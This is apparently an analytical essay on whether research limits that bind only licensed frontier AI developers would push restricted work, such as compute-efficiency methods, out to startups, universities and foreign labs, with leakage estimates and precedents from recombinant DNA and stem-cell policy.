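# Researchers who leave: departures, spinouts and post-employment limits under research rules that bind AI companies

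## Research limits that bind the company and not the researcher

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed several ways of putting them under government control, and some proposals go beyond testing and reporting to limit the research itself. If a limit binds only the company, the company has to stop, but the people who were doing the work can resign and carry on somewhere else.

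A *licensed developer* is a company that needs government permission to develop frontier AI and must obey the conditions of that permission. A *lab-bound rule* is a research limit that applies only to licensed developers. *Restricted research* is the work the rule limits, here mainly methods that get more AI capability from the same computing power. *Leakage* is the share of that research that continues outside the rule because people moved.

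### Why methods matter under a cap on computing power

Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). The model's capability depends on how many operations the developer uses and how much it gets from each one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines algorithmic efficiency as performance per FLOP. A government has some hope of capping the number of operations, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that inspectors can count. A better training method is harder to cap because it is only an idea, and it increases what every permitted chip can do.

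The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to work on superintelligence, has drafted a treaty with a cap of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. The paper uses an estimate from earlier research that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years a legal run at the ceiling would produce a model as capable as one that took about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP to train at the start. After a little over four years, a run at the 10^22 threshold, which needs no approval, would match the capability of an original 10^24 FLOP run.

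The factor of three is at the low end of the estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026), which range from 3 to 60 times a year. At 60, the four years shrink to about fourteen months. The individual estimates are also uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the yearly gain measured on Meta's LLaMA models at fivefold, with a 95% interval from 2 to 10. For LLaMA 2 the gain is fourfold, and the interval extends down to 1, which would mean no gain. Regulators could respond by lowering the cap every year, but *The Closing Window* points out that nobody could govern AI by governing chips if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model.

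The case for restricting research is that a cap on computing power does little to stop people looking for better methods. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), only very tight caps would slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and caps would probably need legal limits alongside them.

The evidence is mixed on how much a small group outside the big companies would contribute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the gain from a new method depends on the scale of training. In small experiments, all the innovations tested came to about 7.9 times the efficiency of the LSTM, an older type of network. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the move from the LSTM to an early version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for a factor of 352 by itself. A startup with few chips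 could therefore have a very good method and be unable to tell. However, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that developers differ by up to 61 times in the computing power they need to reach the same capability. It concluded that a meaningful part of the efficiency gain is proprietary, and departing staff know something about that part. The same study attributes progress at the frontier mainly to more computing power and only modestly to methods, but a cap on computing power would leave methods as the main route to progress.

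### Four departures

Suppose a team at a licensed developer is working on a way to train models with a tenth of the usual computing power. The government orders licensed developers to stop this kind of work, and four members of the team leave.

- (a) The founder resigns and starts a 20-person company to continue the same efficiency project.
- (b) The academic takes a university post, continues the work there and publishes it.
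- (c) The emigrant joins a developer in a country without the rule.
- (d) The evaluator joins an outside organisation that tests AI models for safety, and speaks publicly about the old employer.

The evaluator does no restricted research. She belongs among the cases because a law aimed at the other three can easily catch her too.

### A rule for large companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the fullest argument for regulating large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. Its sample text defines a "covered frontier developer" as an individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the figure as an illustration that lawmakers could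 vary.

Most of their reasons concern the weakness of the alternatives. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its strength to extra computation when answering, and a smaller sibling, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Training compute was already becoming a poor stand-in for danger. It is also hard to measure, because nobody has settled whether to count failed runs or the computation used to generate training data. Rules on uses burden a vast number of harmless users and come too late for dangers that arise during training.

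Companies change more slowly than models, and a legislator can follow a company's spending without understanding its models' architecture. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking, where American law often regulates the institution because its products change quickly, and contrast it with pharmaceuticals, where regulators approve each drug. Some of the risks they worry about come from the developer rather than any particular model, such as poor security around a powerful algorithmic secret. A high threshold for regulation spares startups and lets the government reserve its scarce expertise for the firms that matter most.

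They propose a trigger but no particular set of duties, which could range from disclosure to the kind of oversight that nuclear plants get. They do not suggest a research limit, but if a legislature attached one to their trigger, it would bind the lab.

Ball and Ramakrishnan respond to the objection that a developer might divide itself into several companies, each spending less than $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators have dealt with this tactic before and have tools for it, including veil piercing (treating a company and its owners as one) and the common-control tests of banking law. They add that an attempt would be conspicuous because there are so few firms at the frontier. That seems right for a developer that splits itself, but it does not help with the founder in case (a), whose company is not under common control with the old employer. The new company has its own owners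 and money, and its only tie to the old employer is that its staff once worked there.

The other objection is that a rule for the largest firms will miss dangerous work behind the frontier. They concede that if dangerous capabilities spread widely, entity-based regulation might not be enough, though they think it would still be necessary. They also write that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate everyone else. They are describing a future in which many groups can build dangerous models. With restricted research, this problem arises earlier, because a founder only has to find a method that someone else can use to build a frontier model.

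So a research limit that applies only at the $1 billion threshold leaves all four people free. To reach it, the founder's company would have to spend $50 million a year for each of its 20 people, presumably nearly all of it on computing. If investors did supply that much, the company would come under the rule before spending it, because the rule covers a company that "plans to spend" that amount. A startup that grows that large would therefore lose its exemption, but one that stays small and sells its methods would keep it. Ball and Ramakrishnan count the exemption of small companies as a merit, but it also lets the founder avoid the limit. The academic's university is unlikely to spend close to $1 billion, though whether her old employer could use what she publishes would depend on whether the limit covers adopting a method as well as searching for one. The emigrant is outside the country.

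### A rule for the activity

Article VIII of the MIRI draft instead restricts research by its content, whoever does it. "Restricted Research" includes improvements to training methods that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose systems or "dramatically reduce the computational resources" they need, along with training methods that escape monitoring and the design of better AI chips. An international body would classify this research as Controlled or Banned. Each member state must monitor Controlled Research and prevent Banned Research by "any entity within its jurisdiction".

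"Entity" plainly includes individuals as well as organisations, because Article IX requires penalties for "domestic researchers and organizations". A further paragraph forbids states from assisting or sharing Banned Research, including through funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing.

Scher and colleagues say they are not enthusiastic about restricting research but defend it as necessary. Besides the steady threefold gain, they point to sudden jumps. The transformer alone cut the computing power needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress, and the next such jump might come without warning. They also fear that an approach other than today's deep learning could succeed with far less computing power.

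It is hard to define in advance what research is forbidden. Ball and Ramakrishnan considered direct regulation of dangerous algorithmic secrets but doubted that anyone could write the definition, and an attempt might itself reveal the secrets to foreign adversaries. MIRI's two drafts set different thresholds. *Article VIII*, the version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covers improvements to frontier methods that would improve capabilities or "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use", however small the improvement. It would cover a trick that saves 5% of training cost, which the other draft probably would not, because it uses the word "dramatically". Both drafts leave the boundary to a standing body that can change it.

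Article VIII covers much of the work by departing researchers that a spending trigger would miss. If their work counts as Banned, the founder and the academic have to stop wherever a member state has jurisdiction, whatever their budgets. The emigrant has to stop too if the new country has joined. If it has not, nothing in Article VIII forbids the move or the work, and the treaty relies instead on pressure against the country, such as sanctions and chip export controls. But working remotely does not avoid the restrictions. In the commentary's example, a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and each state is responsible for its part.

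The evaluator may take the job, but it is less clear what she may say. Article X protects people who report violations and voids any contract term, including a non-disclosure agreement, that would limit a protected report. But the protection covers information given in good faith to a member state or to the coalition, and case (d) involves speaking to the public. If her criticism also revealed how a banned method works, the state would have a duty not to let its own institutions help spread it.

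A bill in Congress also restricts an activity. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the ban on superintelligent systems to any "person or entity" and proposes prison terms of up to 20 years for persons. Reason's critical commentary, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), adds that the bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the criminal penalties apply to certain company decision-makers and also to "unaffiliated individuals" who violate the law recklessly. The size of his company would not exempt the founder. But the prohibitions cover systems, not training methods, so an academic who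 publishes a more efficient method and trains nothing with it could fairly argue that they do not apply to her.

### What is in force

As of 1 December 2026, the United States appears to have no research limit in force that binds AI companies rather than individual researchers. The closest measures are voluntary, withdrawn or pending. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes an executive order under which developers may submit models for federal review before release, and export controls that made Anthropic withdraw public access to two models. Those controls limited access to finished models, not research, and the Commerce Department rescinded them by the end of June. States have AI laws, but the ones mentioned in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) deal with risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports.

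The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would mostly require the same things, which *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes as plans for managing severe risks, incident reports and outside review. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That power comes closer to a lab-bound limit, and an order under it would be lab-bound in the full sense if it covered research and named only the company. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, was still reworking it at the start of December, and that the additions concerned disclosure and audits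 for AI systems that help to build their successors.

These drafts commonly set their thresholds by company size. Anthropic's framework, published in June 2026, would cover developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending, Baker Botts reports. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the commentary newsletter amuse on X, puts the top tier of the FRONTIER Act at more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months, counting affiliates. Counting affiliates keeps a company from avoiding the threshold by splitting itself up, but a company founded by former employees is not an affiliate. If Congress attached a research limit to any of these thresholds, a researcher who left to found a company below it could continue the restricted work.

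### The job, the disclosure, the assistance and the research

A government that wanted to follow people out of the door could restrict four different things, and proposals often run them together.

A rule could restrict the job by forbidding a former employee to work for certain employers, or to start a competing firm, for a set time, regardless of what the work involves. A restriction on disclosure lets the person take any job but forbids passing on certain information. A restriction on assistance forbids helping certain recipients, such as a foreign developer, even if the helper reveals no secret and hands over no document. A restriction on the research forbids anyone to do the work itself, including people who never worked for a licensed developer. Article VIII restricts the research directly, and its paragraph on teaching, publishing and collaboration adds duties on disclosure and assistance.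 It does not restrict which jobs researchers take, although Article IX would let inspectors monitor where they work.

The table gives the likely reach of each restriction if it stood alone.

| Restriction on | (a) Founder | (b) Academic | (c) Emigrant | (d) Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The job | Stops the startup | Stops the post only if the bar includes universities | Depends on enforcement abroad | Stops her if the bar includes evaluators |
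| Disclosure | Allows the project without the old employer's secrets | Allows publication of independent results | Allows the job; breaches are hard to detect | May silence her |
| Assistance | No effect unless the startup serves a forbidden recipient | May reach foreign students or partners | Stops the work if the law follows him abroad | Usually no effect |
| The research | Stops the project | Stops the project | Depends on whether the law follows him abroad | No effect |

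A bar on the job is the easiest of these to check, because employers and starting dates are recorded. It also fits the purpose worst, since it can keep the evaluator from work the government presumably wants done, but doesn't stop a newcomer who never worked for a licensed developer from running the founder's project. A bar on the research fits much better, but someone then has to examine an experiment in a small office or a university department and decide whether it is forbidden.

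## The argument that restricted research would move elsewhere

A lab-bound rule would push research out of licensed developers, instead of ending it, only if four things are true:

1. The rule makes staying less attractive to some of the people who do restricted research.
2. Those people can lawfully do the same work elsewhere.
3. They can do it well enough there to matter.
4. What they find spreads to others who can use it.

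The argument depends on all four. A rule could make many researchers unhappy without causing much research to move elsewhere, for instance if most of them took another project at the same company, or if the startups they founded could not afford the experiments.

### Who would want to leave

A researcher who has spent years on training methods would lose her subject when the rule took effect. Her employer could offer her other work, and many people would accept it. Others chose research because it let them pursue a problem, and such scientists have worked around limits they disliked in the past. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) report in *Growing Stem Cells* that when DuPont enforced its patent rights over mice bred to develop cancer, many geneticists tried to ignore or subvert the company's terms, and those with the most resources did the most to resist.

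Pay is the obvious reason to stay. Staff at large AI companies often hold shares that they receive in full only after some years, and they lose the rest if they resign early. A startup also pays in shares, but those may never be worth anything. The prospect of losing shares can keep even unhappy staff at a company, but it is a weaker incentive if the rule itself lowers the shares' value. Loyalty also holds people back less than it seems to, because people are often loyal to a team, and a team can leave together, as in case (a).

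A better objection is that many of these people want a slowdown. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a request for the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the signatories asked for an international effort so that governments and companies could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 names a day after publication, and Willison (2026) gave 1,324 a few days later. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe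 Superintelligence.

The letter is good evidence that a large group of insiders would not see a research limit as an outrage, but weaker evidence that they would obey one that binds only the labs. They asked for tools to slow down later and for an international approach, and they gave up little by signing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each might accept a slowdown that bound everyone but fears slowing down alone. A rule that binds only the labs solves this problem among the licensed developers but recreates it between them and everyone else. Someone who signed in July could reasonably decide that the rule was pointless once three former colleagues had raised money to continue the restricted research.

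Leakage also depends on the people who did not sign. If a third of a research group welcomes the rule, a third tolerates it and a third resents it, the startups will recruit from the last third. The rule would then move some of the work from a supervised company with many cautious employees to an unsupervised one with few. The amount of work that moved might be small, but it would be in a worse place from the government's point of view.

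### Whether the work could continue outside

If a rule binds only the labs, the second premise is true almost by definition. The founder and the academic may still have to keep their old employer's secrets, but the rule leaves them free to research the subject.

The best objection is that startups may not stay exempt. A legislature that saw whole teams leaving to join them could extend the rule, and investors who expected this would hesitate to fund work that might become illegal before it earned anything. How much this deters people depends on how quickly the legislature would act. When the United States first regulated genetic engineering, federal law was never extended to cover the work in private companies.

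The main objection to the third premise is that the founder loses access to the old employer's computing power, along with its code, data and colleagues. This loss matters most for methods whose advantage, like the transformer's, appears only in large training runs. But some methods can be shown to work in small experiments, and a startup can rent chips or take a half-tested idea to a partner that has its own.

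Automation makes this premise harder to judge. The July letter opens with the leading companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. If they are right, a team's output will depend less on its size and more on the AI systems it can use. A startup with access to a strong public model might lose little by being small. But if the best research systems stay inside the licensed developers, the startup would be much further behind than its smaller staff alone would leave it.

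The academic publishes results, but the founder, whose startup sells a method, wants to keep it secret from anyone who has not paid. If the rule forbids licensed developers to adopt new methods as well as to search for them, the founder also loses his richest domestic customers. That would seriously hinder the business, but he could still sell to a developer abroad, and anyone abroad could still read the academic's papers. The emigrant in case (c) already works for a developer that can use the results, so they do not need to spread.

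### A hypothetical calculation

A rough estimate of leakage multiplies three quantities:

leakage = share of researchers who leave × share of leavers who continue the restricted work × their productivity outside relative to inside

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10% of the researchers leave, half of those continue the restricted work, and they get 30% as much done as before because they have fewer chips and colleagues. Leakage is then 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.015, or 1.5% of the work done before the restrictions.

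Now suppose the work really depends on 150 people. Fifty of them leave, all continue the work, and their productivity is again 30%. Leakage is 50/150 × 1 × 0.30 = 0.10, or 10%.

When research is concentrated among a few people, a few departures can remove a large share of those who contribute most. Suppose the licensed developers employ 1,500 researchers, including the 150. Fifty departures would be only 3.3% of the staff, and a calculation by headcount would put leakage at 1%, even though a tenth of the work would continue elsewhere. A regulator who watched the resignation rate would see nothing unusual. The formula is accurate only if it weights people by what they contribute.

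The three quantities also affect one another. Fifty people from the same few teams are more likely to continue the research than fifty strangers who resign one at a time, because the strangers will scatter and many will change subject. The teammates will probably also be more productive, since they already know how to work together. If their productivity were 60% instead of 30%, leakage would double to 20%.

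Even if 20% of the research effort leaked, the rule would have removed four-fifths of it, so the argument about leakage is weaker than it sounds if progress is proportional to effort. But a tenth of the effort could yield more than a tenth of the progress, because large groups duplicate each other's work and try the best ideas first. The table shows how much this matters, using the MIRI treaty draft's threshold of 10^22 FLOP. It gives the time before a training run at that threshold would match an original 10^24 FLOP run. It assumes that all of the threefold yearly gain came from research that the rule now stops, except for what leaks.

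| Leakage | Progress proportional to effort | Progress proportional to the square root of effort |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4 years | 4 years |
| 10% | 42 years | 13 years |
| 1.5% | 280 years | 34 years |

The square root only illustrates diminishing returns, and the longer periods are not forecasts. But the choice between the two columns matters about as much as whether talent is widespread or concentrated.

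The formula also leaves out newcomers. A leaver can hire and train people who never worked for a licensed developer. Fifty leavers at 30% of their old productivity do as much work as 15 people did before. If each leaver trained one recruit who achieved half as much as the leaver, the total would rise to 22.5, and leakage would rise from 10% to 15%. The formula also does not distinguish people who leave because of the rule from people who would have founded a startup anyway. Both groups continue the work, but only the first group's departures count against the rule.

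The formula also leaves out time. A startup may achieve almost nothing in its first year, while it raises money and builds its systems, and a great deal in its third. And because the formula measures effort, it doesn't account for whether results spread. Leakage of 1.5% would matter more than leakage of 10% if the 1.5% produced one published method as important as the transformer and the 10% produced only secrets that nobody used.

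### Recombinant DNA

Governments have previously restricted research at some institutions but not others. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1974, scientists in the field called for a pause on certain experiments until an international meeting could consider the hazards. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then issued guidelines in June 1976 that prohibited some experiments for the time being and set containment levels for the rest.

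NIH (1976) announced that the guidelines would govern its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors, and that it expected other laboratories to adopt them. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the original version was binding only on research with NIH support. Other federal agencies later agreed to require compliance from the researchers they funded. *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, a government paper, states that no statute allowed the government to make a privately funded institution comply. Instead, the government let applicants who certified their compliance have their patents processed sooner. Congress considered bills that would have covered industry but passed none, though some states and localities made their own rules and many companies volunteered to comply.

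Genentech therefore had a legal freedom that university laboratories lacked. The small private firm had grown out of the San Francisco research community and was competing with university groups to make bacteria produce human insulin. Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, explains that the strictest containment level, P4, applied to experiments with dangerous or human genetic material and restricted them to the equivalent of a military biological warfare laboratory. Genentech's researchers succeeded in August 1978, while Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard was still trying.

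Genentech's method probably mattered more than the exemption. The company used genes that chemists had assembled from their components, not a gene taken from human tissue. Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin* reports that Harvard's work with cloned genes faced more extensive legal restrictions. According to Stern, artificial gene synthesis had advanced during the pause on recombinant DNA experiments, when a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built an artificial gene after nine years of work by 24 postdoctoral researchers. When one technique is restricted, work on related techniques can continue and may reach the same goal.

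Stern attributes Genentech's success largely to focus. A university laboratory has to train students and answer general scientific questions, while Genentech had to deliver a few products or go bankrupt. This supports the premise that a small outside group can do important work. It is weak evidence that restrictions drive people out, because the prospect of a valuable product was reason enough to start a company. Gilbert, too, helped found a company, Biogen.

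His group's trip to England is closer to the emigrant's case. The Harvard Crimson (1978) reported that the team went because Britain's less stringent regulations made it the only place where they could do the experiment. In the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, Gilbert described taking a group of students and postdoctoral researchers to Porton Down, a British military research site, with all their materials in what he called "a laboratory in a kit". They had one attempt, and it failed. Dried rat DNA on a piece of laboratory equipment had apparently contaminated the human material before the trip, so they isolated the rat insulin gene, which they already had.

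Gilbert gave a different reason from the newspaper's. He recalled that human insulin required much more severe restrictions than his earlier work, and Porton Down could meet them. If so, he went abroad to comply with strict containment, and the trip is poor evidence of evasion. Still, it shows that a team can send one stage of a project abroad without anyone resigning or emigrating. AI researchers would find this easier than Gilbert did, since they can run an experiment on foreign chips from their desks.

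The comparison with AI fails in two ways. NIH let most of the work continue with precautions, so a biologist who stayed at a university lost time and convenience but kept her subject. A ban on restricted research would take a researcher's subject away, which is a stronger reason to leave. But the exemption for private companies did limited harm, because the fear was that a dangerous organism would escape from a laboratory, and a company could contain its organisms as well as a university could. A startup whose only product is a cheaper way to train powerful models has no equivalent precaution to take, so it can comply only by closing.

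### Embryonic stem cells

The case with the best numbers is research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998, with money from the company Geron because federal funds could not pay for research that destroyed embryos. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support work on cell lines that already existed but not on new ones. Scientists could still use private, state or local money for anything the states allowed. A university could do both kinds of work if it kept the laboratories separate.

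Aaron Levine, then a doctoral student at Princeton, studied whether stem-cell scientists were leaving. He published the first results in *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006), and California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes the main figures. Heads of stem-cell laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as heads of other biomedical laboratories to have received a job offer in the previous year, and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad. About 34% of the stem-cell scientists' offers were for posts in California, which had voted $3 billion for the field in 2004, compared with 11% of the other researchers' offers.

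Scientists who receive job offers do not necessarily move, and a fashionable field attracts offers whatever the government does. *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006), a second paper from the same surveys, looks more directly at intentions. In the autumn of 2005, Levine wrote to 1,033 stem-cell scientists, received 365 usable replies, and compared the respondents with 1,029 biomedical researchers in less contentious fields. Among heads of laboratories, 34% of the stem-cell scientists thought they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, against 21% of the others. Even if the policy explained the whole difference, it would account for only 13 of the 34 percentage points, and the other 21 would reflect how often biomedical researchers ordinarily expect to move.

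Restrictive state laws seem to have made stem-cell scientists more inclined to leave. In a regression that controlled for age, tenure and other differences between states, scientists in states with such laws rated their likelihood of leaving 1.1 points higher on a ten-point scale. But when Levine asked what would most influence a move, 37% of laboratory heads chose the strength of the new institution's network of collaborators, and only 15% chose state funding for stem-cell research. This suggests that one departure from a licensed developer makes another more likely, because the first person to leave becomes a collaborator for the others.

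Fewer people went abroad than the offers suggested. Publication records from 1998 to 2008 show that more human embryonic stem-cell researchers moved abroad in 2003, but the rise was too small to be statistically reliable and soon reversed. The increase in moves to California was clearer. Among researchers who changed cities, the share who went there rose from 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006. Most of the visible movement was to a friendlier state within the United States.

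Furman and colleagues tracked research rather than people, counting how often later papers by American and foreign scientists cited 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells. Because the American share of world science was changing anyway, they made the same count for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. That field had also begun with an American breakthrough in 1998, no comparable policy affected it, and laboratories could not easily switch between the two fields. They estimated the policy's effect as the change in American citations relative to foreign ones in stem cells, minus the same change in RNA interference, which economists call a difference-in-differences design.

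By this measure, American output fell 59% below the expected level in 2002 and 2003. The shortfall was 29% from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 the data no longer showed a reliable difference. Scientists at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while those at other institutions recovered only in part. Harvard, for example, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004, had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept the work physically separate from federally funded research. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dropped in 2001 and then returned to normal. Little state funding had arrived when the recovery began, so private money and foreign partners probably explain more of it.

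The size of the initial fall is uncertain. American output was already 51% below expectations in 2001, too early for a policy announced that August to have affected many publications. Furman and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty after the 2000 election, and they accept that the same uncertainty may explain some of the later fall. When they used other kinds of stem-cell research for comparison, the fall was significant only in 2002 and 2003, but they distrust that comparison because scientists could switch between the fields. Citation data also can't be used to separate work on the approved cell lines from work on new ones. The study shows that a field can recover from a restriction, but not how much forbidden work continued.

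The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* goes further, arguing that the limits increased stem-cell research worldwide because they prompted states, companies and donors to pay for it. The figures from Furman and colleagues do not support this for the early years in the United States. They fit a slower process, in which a restriction sets a field back about three years and then loses much of its effect as other money arrives. If AI startups followed the same path, an estimate of leakage made one year after the rule would be far too low.

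There are good reasons to doubt that the stem-cell findings would apply to AI. The stem-cell policy withdrew public money but left the richest private institutions free to continue, and they led the recovery. A rule that binds AI labs would instead restrict the richest institutions and leave the work to people with less money. Furman and colleagues also warn that private money was able to fill the gap partly because the field was small. Harvard's stem-cell institute paid out $15.6 million in research funds in 2009, which would pay for little frontier AI training, though it might support much small-scale work on methods.

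They expect scientists to evade a funding condition most when the field is exciting, other money is available and the scientists reject the reasons for the policy. AI clearly meets the first condition, and investors make the second likely. The July letter bears on the third. Most stem-cell scientists thought the 2001 limits were a mistake, whereas many AI researchers have publicly asked for the means to slow down. If AI researchers regarded a rule as fair, they could evade it less than stem-cell scientists evaded the 2001 limits. A rule that stopped them while their former colleagues carried on would lose much of that goodwill.

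### Embryo editing

Press reports in 2025 described startups that wanted to edit the genes of human embryos and were looking for countries that would permit it. These companies support the premise that restrictions make people look elsewhere, and they suggest that a founder may choose a jurisdiction before there is any laboratory to move. But a company that is looking for a country may never work in one. The obstacles at home also apply to anyone who wants to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, so they resemble a rule on the activity, like Article VIII, more than a lab-bound rule. A founder has to go abroad to avoid a rule on the activity, but could avoid a lab-bound rule by opening a new office nearby.

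Embryo editing is also harder to move than AI research. It needs a clinic, doctors and prospective parents, all in a place where the authorities can find them. If it succeeds, a child is born. An AI team, by contrast, can work from several countries at once and send its results anywhere as a file.

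## Startups, universities and other countries as destinations

Researchers who leave to found a startup, join a university or move abroad could all continue the restricted research, but under different conditions. The table compares those conditions, assuming the rule binds only licensed developers.

| | Startup | University | Developer abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Investors, who may provide over $1 billion before there is a product | Mostly grants | The company's own budget |
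| Computing power | Rented chips, or chips from an investor | Usually enough for small experiments | Ample at large companies, except where export controls limit chips |
| Colleagues | Often the old team | Students and other academics | Mostly strangers |
| Secrecy | Keeps a method for itself and its customers | Publishes it | Usually keeps it, though some developers publish |
| Coverage by the rule | None while the company is below the threshold | None | None |

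Computing power is the easiest of these to price. Suppose, using round numbers, that a rented chip completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. The MIRI draft requires approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP, and a run of that size would take about 6,900 chip-hours and cost about $14,000. A run of 10^24 FLOP would cost $1.4 million, and one of 10^26 FLOP would cost $140 million. A professor could pay for the smallest run from an ordinary grant, but only a company with rich investors could pay for the largest. Real projects cost more than a single run because many experiments fail.

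### Neolabs

A departing researcher could join one of many investor-backed *neolabs*, AI startups that put research first and often have no product. Their founders have usually worked at a large AI company. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites a count by The Economist of 29 neolabs that started within a two-year period and raised $23 billion in total, an average of about $790 million each. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. Slightly more than half had published code, often as a research demonstration.

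Radical Ventures, a fund that invests in neolabs, gives higher figures of more than 40 companies and $40 billion over three years. The two sets of figures cover different periods, so they may not conflict, and the average per company is similar. But the money is unevenly spread. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, has reportedly raised $8 billion. If The Economist's total includes all of that, the other 28 companies average about $540 million.

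These companies make it easier to leave a licensed developer, because a researcher who joins an existing neolab can begin almost at once. A successful neolab may eventually grow large enough for the rule to cover it. Anthropic is a precedent for such growth. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) notes that former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic, which by late 2025 expected to reach revenue of $9 billion a year. That growth took years, and a neolab could do a lot of restricted research in that time.

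### Discovery Loop

On 5 August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced that he was leaving after 27 years to start Discovery Loop with three long-standing colleagues, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion* reports that the company closed its first funding round in December, when its founding team had 43 members.

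The company wants to automate the cycle in which a researcher proposes a hypothesis, runs an experiment, evaluates the result and learns from it. In the launch announcement, which he and Jacobs published through Radical Ventures, Dean says the company will start with machine-learning research and be its own first customer. By December it had run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", in which AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) try to improve its models and infrastructure. Whether a loop would count as restricted research depends on what it improves. A loop that finds a cheaper way to train a model would probably count, while one that speeds up file storage might not. An inspector would have trouble telling them apart, because the same agents could do both.

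Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) reports that Discovery Loop received thousands of job applications in its first 24 hours and held more than 400 in-person interviews before it had an office. It had not announced a product or launch date. Dean also claims that each team member is at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations he knows, but the company has published no data to support this. In the earlier leakage example, 50 of the 150 most important researchers left and were 30% as productive outside. If they became ten times as productive as before they left, those 50 would do more than three times the work of the original 150, which is hard to believe. But even if they only worked as well as before, leakage would rise from 10% to 33%.

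Google's support makes that more plausible. Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Google would be a founding investor and cloud partner, and that the two companies would collaborate on a research framework for machine-learning systems. The founder in case (a) would have had to find his own chips, but Google will supply the new company's computing power for at least the first year, according to GeekWire.

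A licensed developer could also use this kind of arrangement to benefit from restricted research without doing any. Google could stop looking for more efficient training methods while owning part of a company that looked for them and supplying it with chips. A rule that covered only a developer's own laboratories would allow this. There is no sign that Dean and Google had this use in mind, and no rule restricting such research was in force.

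### Flapping Airplanes

Flapping Airplanes is closer to the founder's project, since it wants to build AI that needs less data and is cheaper to train and run. UA.News' *AI startup Flapping Airplanes raises $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says the new round came nine months after the company raised its first $180 million. Ámbito's *Neolabs* reports that the company has nothing on sale and plans to commercialise its technology once it is developed.

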